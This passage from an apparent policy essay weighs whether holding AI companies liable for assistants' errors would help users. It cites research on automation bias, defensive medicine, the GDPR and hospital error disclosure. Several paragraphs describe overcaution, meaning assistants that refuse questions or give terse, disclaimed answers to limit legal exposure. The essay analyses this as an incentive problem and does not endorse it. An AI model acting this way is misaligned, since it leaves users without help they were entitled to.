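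The oversight rule may be less effective, because knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people often cannot do what such policies require. The policies may then help justify using a faulty system. The maze experiments suggest that a company would do better to make mistakes easy to see than to remind people that mistakes happen.

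These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment agreed in 2026 moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, mainly because the standards were late. The duties will not cover most general-purpose assistants. The high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a chatbot that advises landlords. The act mainly requires the company behind such a chatbot to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

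### Would liability do more harm than good?

Liability can make companies too cautious. A subscriber who pays £20 a month and asks 100 questions in that time pays 20p for each. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time, with the same £50 gain and £300 loss as before. Each answer then benefits the user by £46.50 on average. But if the company had to cover every loss, it would expect to pay £3 for an answer that brings in 20p, so it would do better to refuse the question.

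There is good evidence from medicine that liability can encourage defensive behavior. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that when American states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the earlier treatment had evidently protected doctors more than patients. AI companies that respond to liability by refusing requests risk losing users, who notice a refusal immediately and can switch to another assistant. Making companies liable only for errors that reasonable testing would have caught would also weaken the incentive to refuse.

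Users may also take less care if someone else will pay for mistakes. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied an American law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft after 18 years. Accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots were more careful. The finding matters more for code and other work that users can check than for legal advice.

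Liability gives large companies an advantage in legal advice, testing and insurance, which cost a small company more per customer. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, imposed similar costs, and Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Compensation doesn't give large companies the same advantage, because it grows with the number of people harmed. A startup with few assets may even have an advantage, since it can go bankrupt instead of paying. Requiring insurance would remove that advantage, but it would also keep out startups that no insurer will cover.

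Liability might also make assistants less informative. Each reason an assistant gives is another statement that could be wrong, and stricter liability would make publishing error rates legally riskier. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer one-line answers, a blanket disclaimer and no testing. The EU's new rules on disclosing evidence give companies less to gain from secrecy, but companies can still benefit from not testing. Lawmakers could also encourage testing by protecting companies that test properly and publish the results, or by treating a failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

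Some evidence on whether admitting errors leads to lawsuits comes from hospitals. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation in the early 2000s. New claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, according to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not explain the whole drop. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that state laws keeping doctors' apologies out of court did not reduce malpractice claims. Companies may therefore be able to afford to admit errors if they also offer payment, but admitting an error and paying nothing could give customers a reason to sue.
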